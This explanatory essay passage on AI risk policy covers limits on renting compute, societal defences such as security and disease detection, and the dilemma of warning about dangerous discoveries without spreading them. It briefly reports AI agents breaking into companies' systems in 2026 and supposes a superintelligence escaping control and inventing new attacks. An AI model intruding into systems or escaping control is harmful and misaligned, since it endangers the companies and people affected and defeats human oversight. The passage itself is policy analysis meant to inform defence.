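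The limit is hard to set. A rule that covered someone renting ten chips for two weeks would also affect many students and small businesses. People could also turn to online marketplaces where many small owners rent out their chips. These marketplaces were tiny in 2024. One of them, Akash, offered only 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, an older type, according to the dissertation.

Society can also defend itself against a careless developer's system without knowing who will build it. Software companies can fix flaws before attackers find them, and health authorities can get better at detecting and containing new diseases. A 2024 dissertation argued that slowing the spread of dangerous information by even a few days could give people time to fix the systems at risk. In its example, a secret reaches 625 new people in the fourth round if each person who learns it tells five others, but only one new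 person if each tells one.

In 2026, AI agents from several large labs broke into real companies' systems, which has strengthened the case for better computer security. Better security helps with every version of the risk and is useful even if no breakthrough comes.

Scher and colleagues argue that defences won't be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be much easier to carry out than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, there could be a period when AI can attack software that nobody has yet secured. A superintelligence might also invent methods of attack that nobody had prepared for. Defences therefore work better against people misusing a moderately powerful system than against a very powerful system that escapes control.

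### Warning people without spreading the idea

Many of these measures depend on someone recognising a dangerous idea and telling others about it. A vague warning is easy to ignore, but a detailed one may teach careless developers how to use the idea. Even a warning without technical details can show them which approach to try. An official list of banned research would have the same problem, because it would point to the approaches that governments thought most likely to work.

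Trying to suppress an idea can also attract attention to it. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and by then the article was famous.

A private warning avoids some of this, but whether it helps depends on how soon other people would find the idea anyway. Suppose they would need two years, and a warning to governments and a few labs leaks after six months. The defenders get a six-month head start, but careless developers get the idea 18 months earlier. If other people were only three months from finding it, the same warning would give the defenders three months to prepare, and careless developers would get the idea hardly any sooner.

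The discoverer usually can't tell which of these situations they are in. Asking other experts would improve the estimate and guard against one overconfident person deciding alone, but each expert could also leak the idea. The discoverer can limit this risk by asking about the general type of discovery before revealing the method. It also makes sense to start with reversible steps, such as offering access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can later withdraw that access but can't take back a published method.
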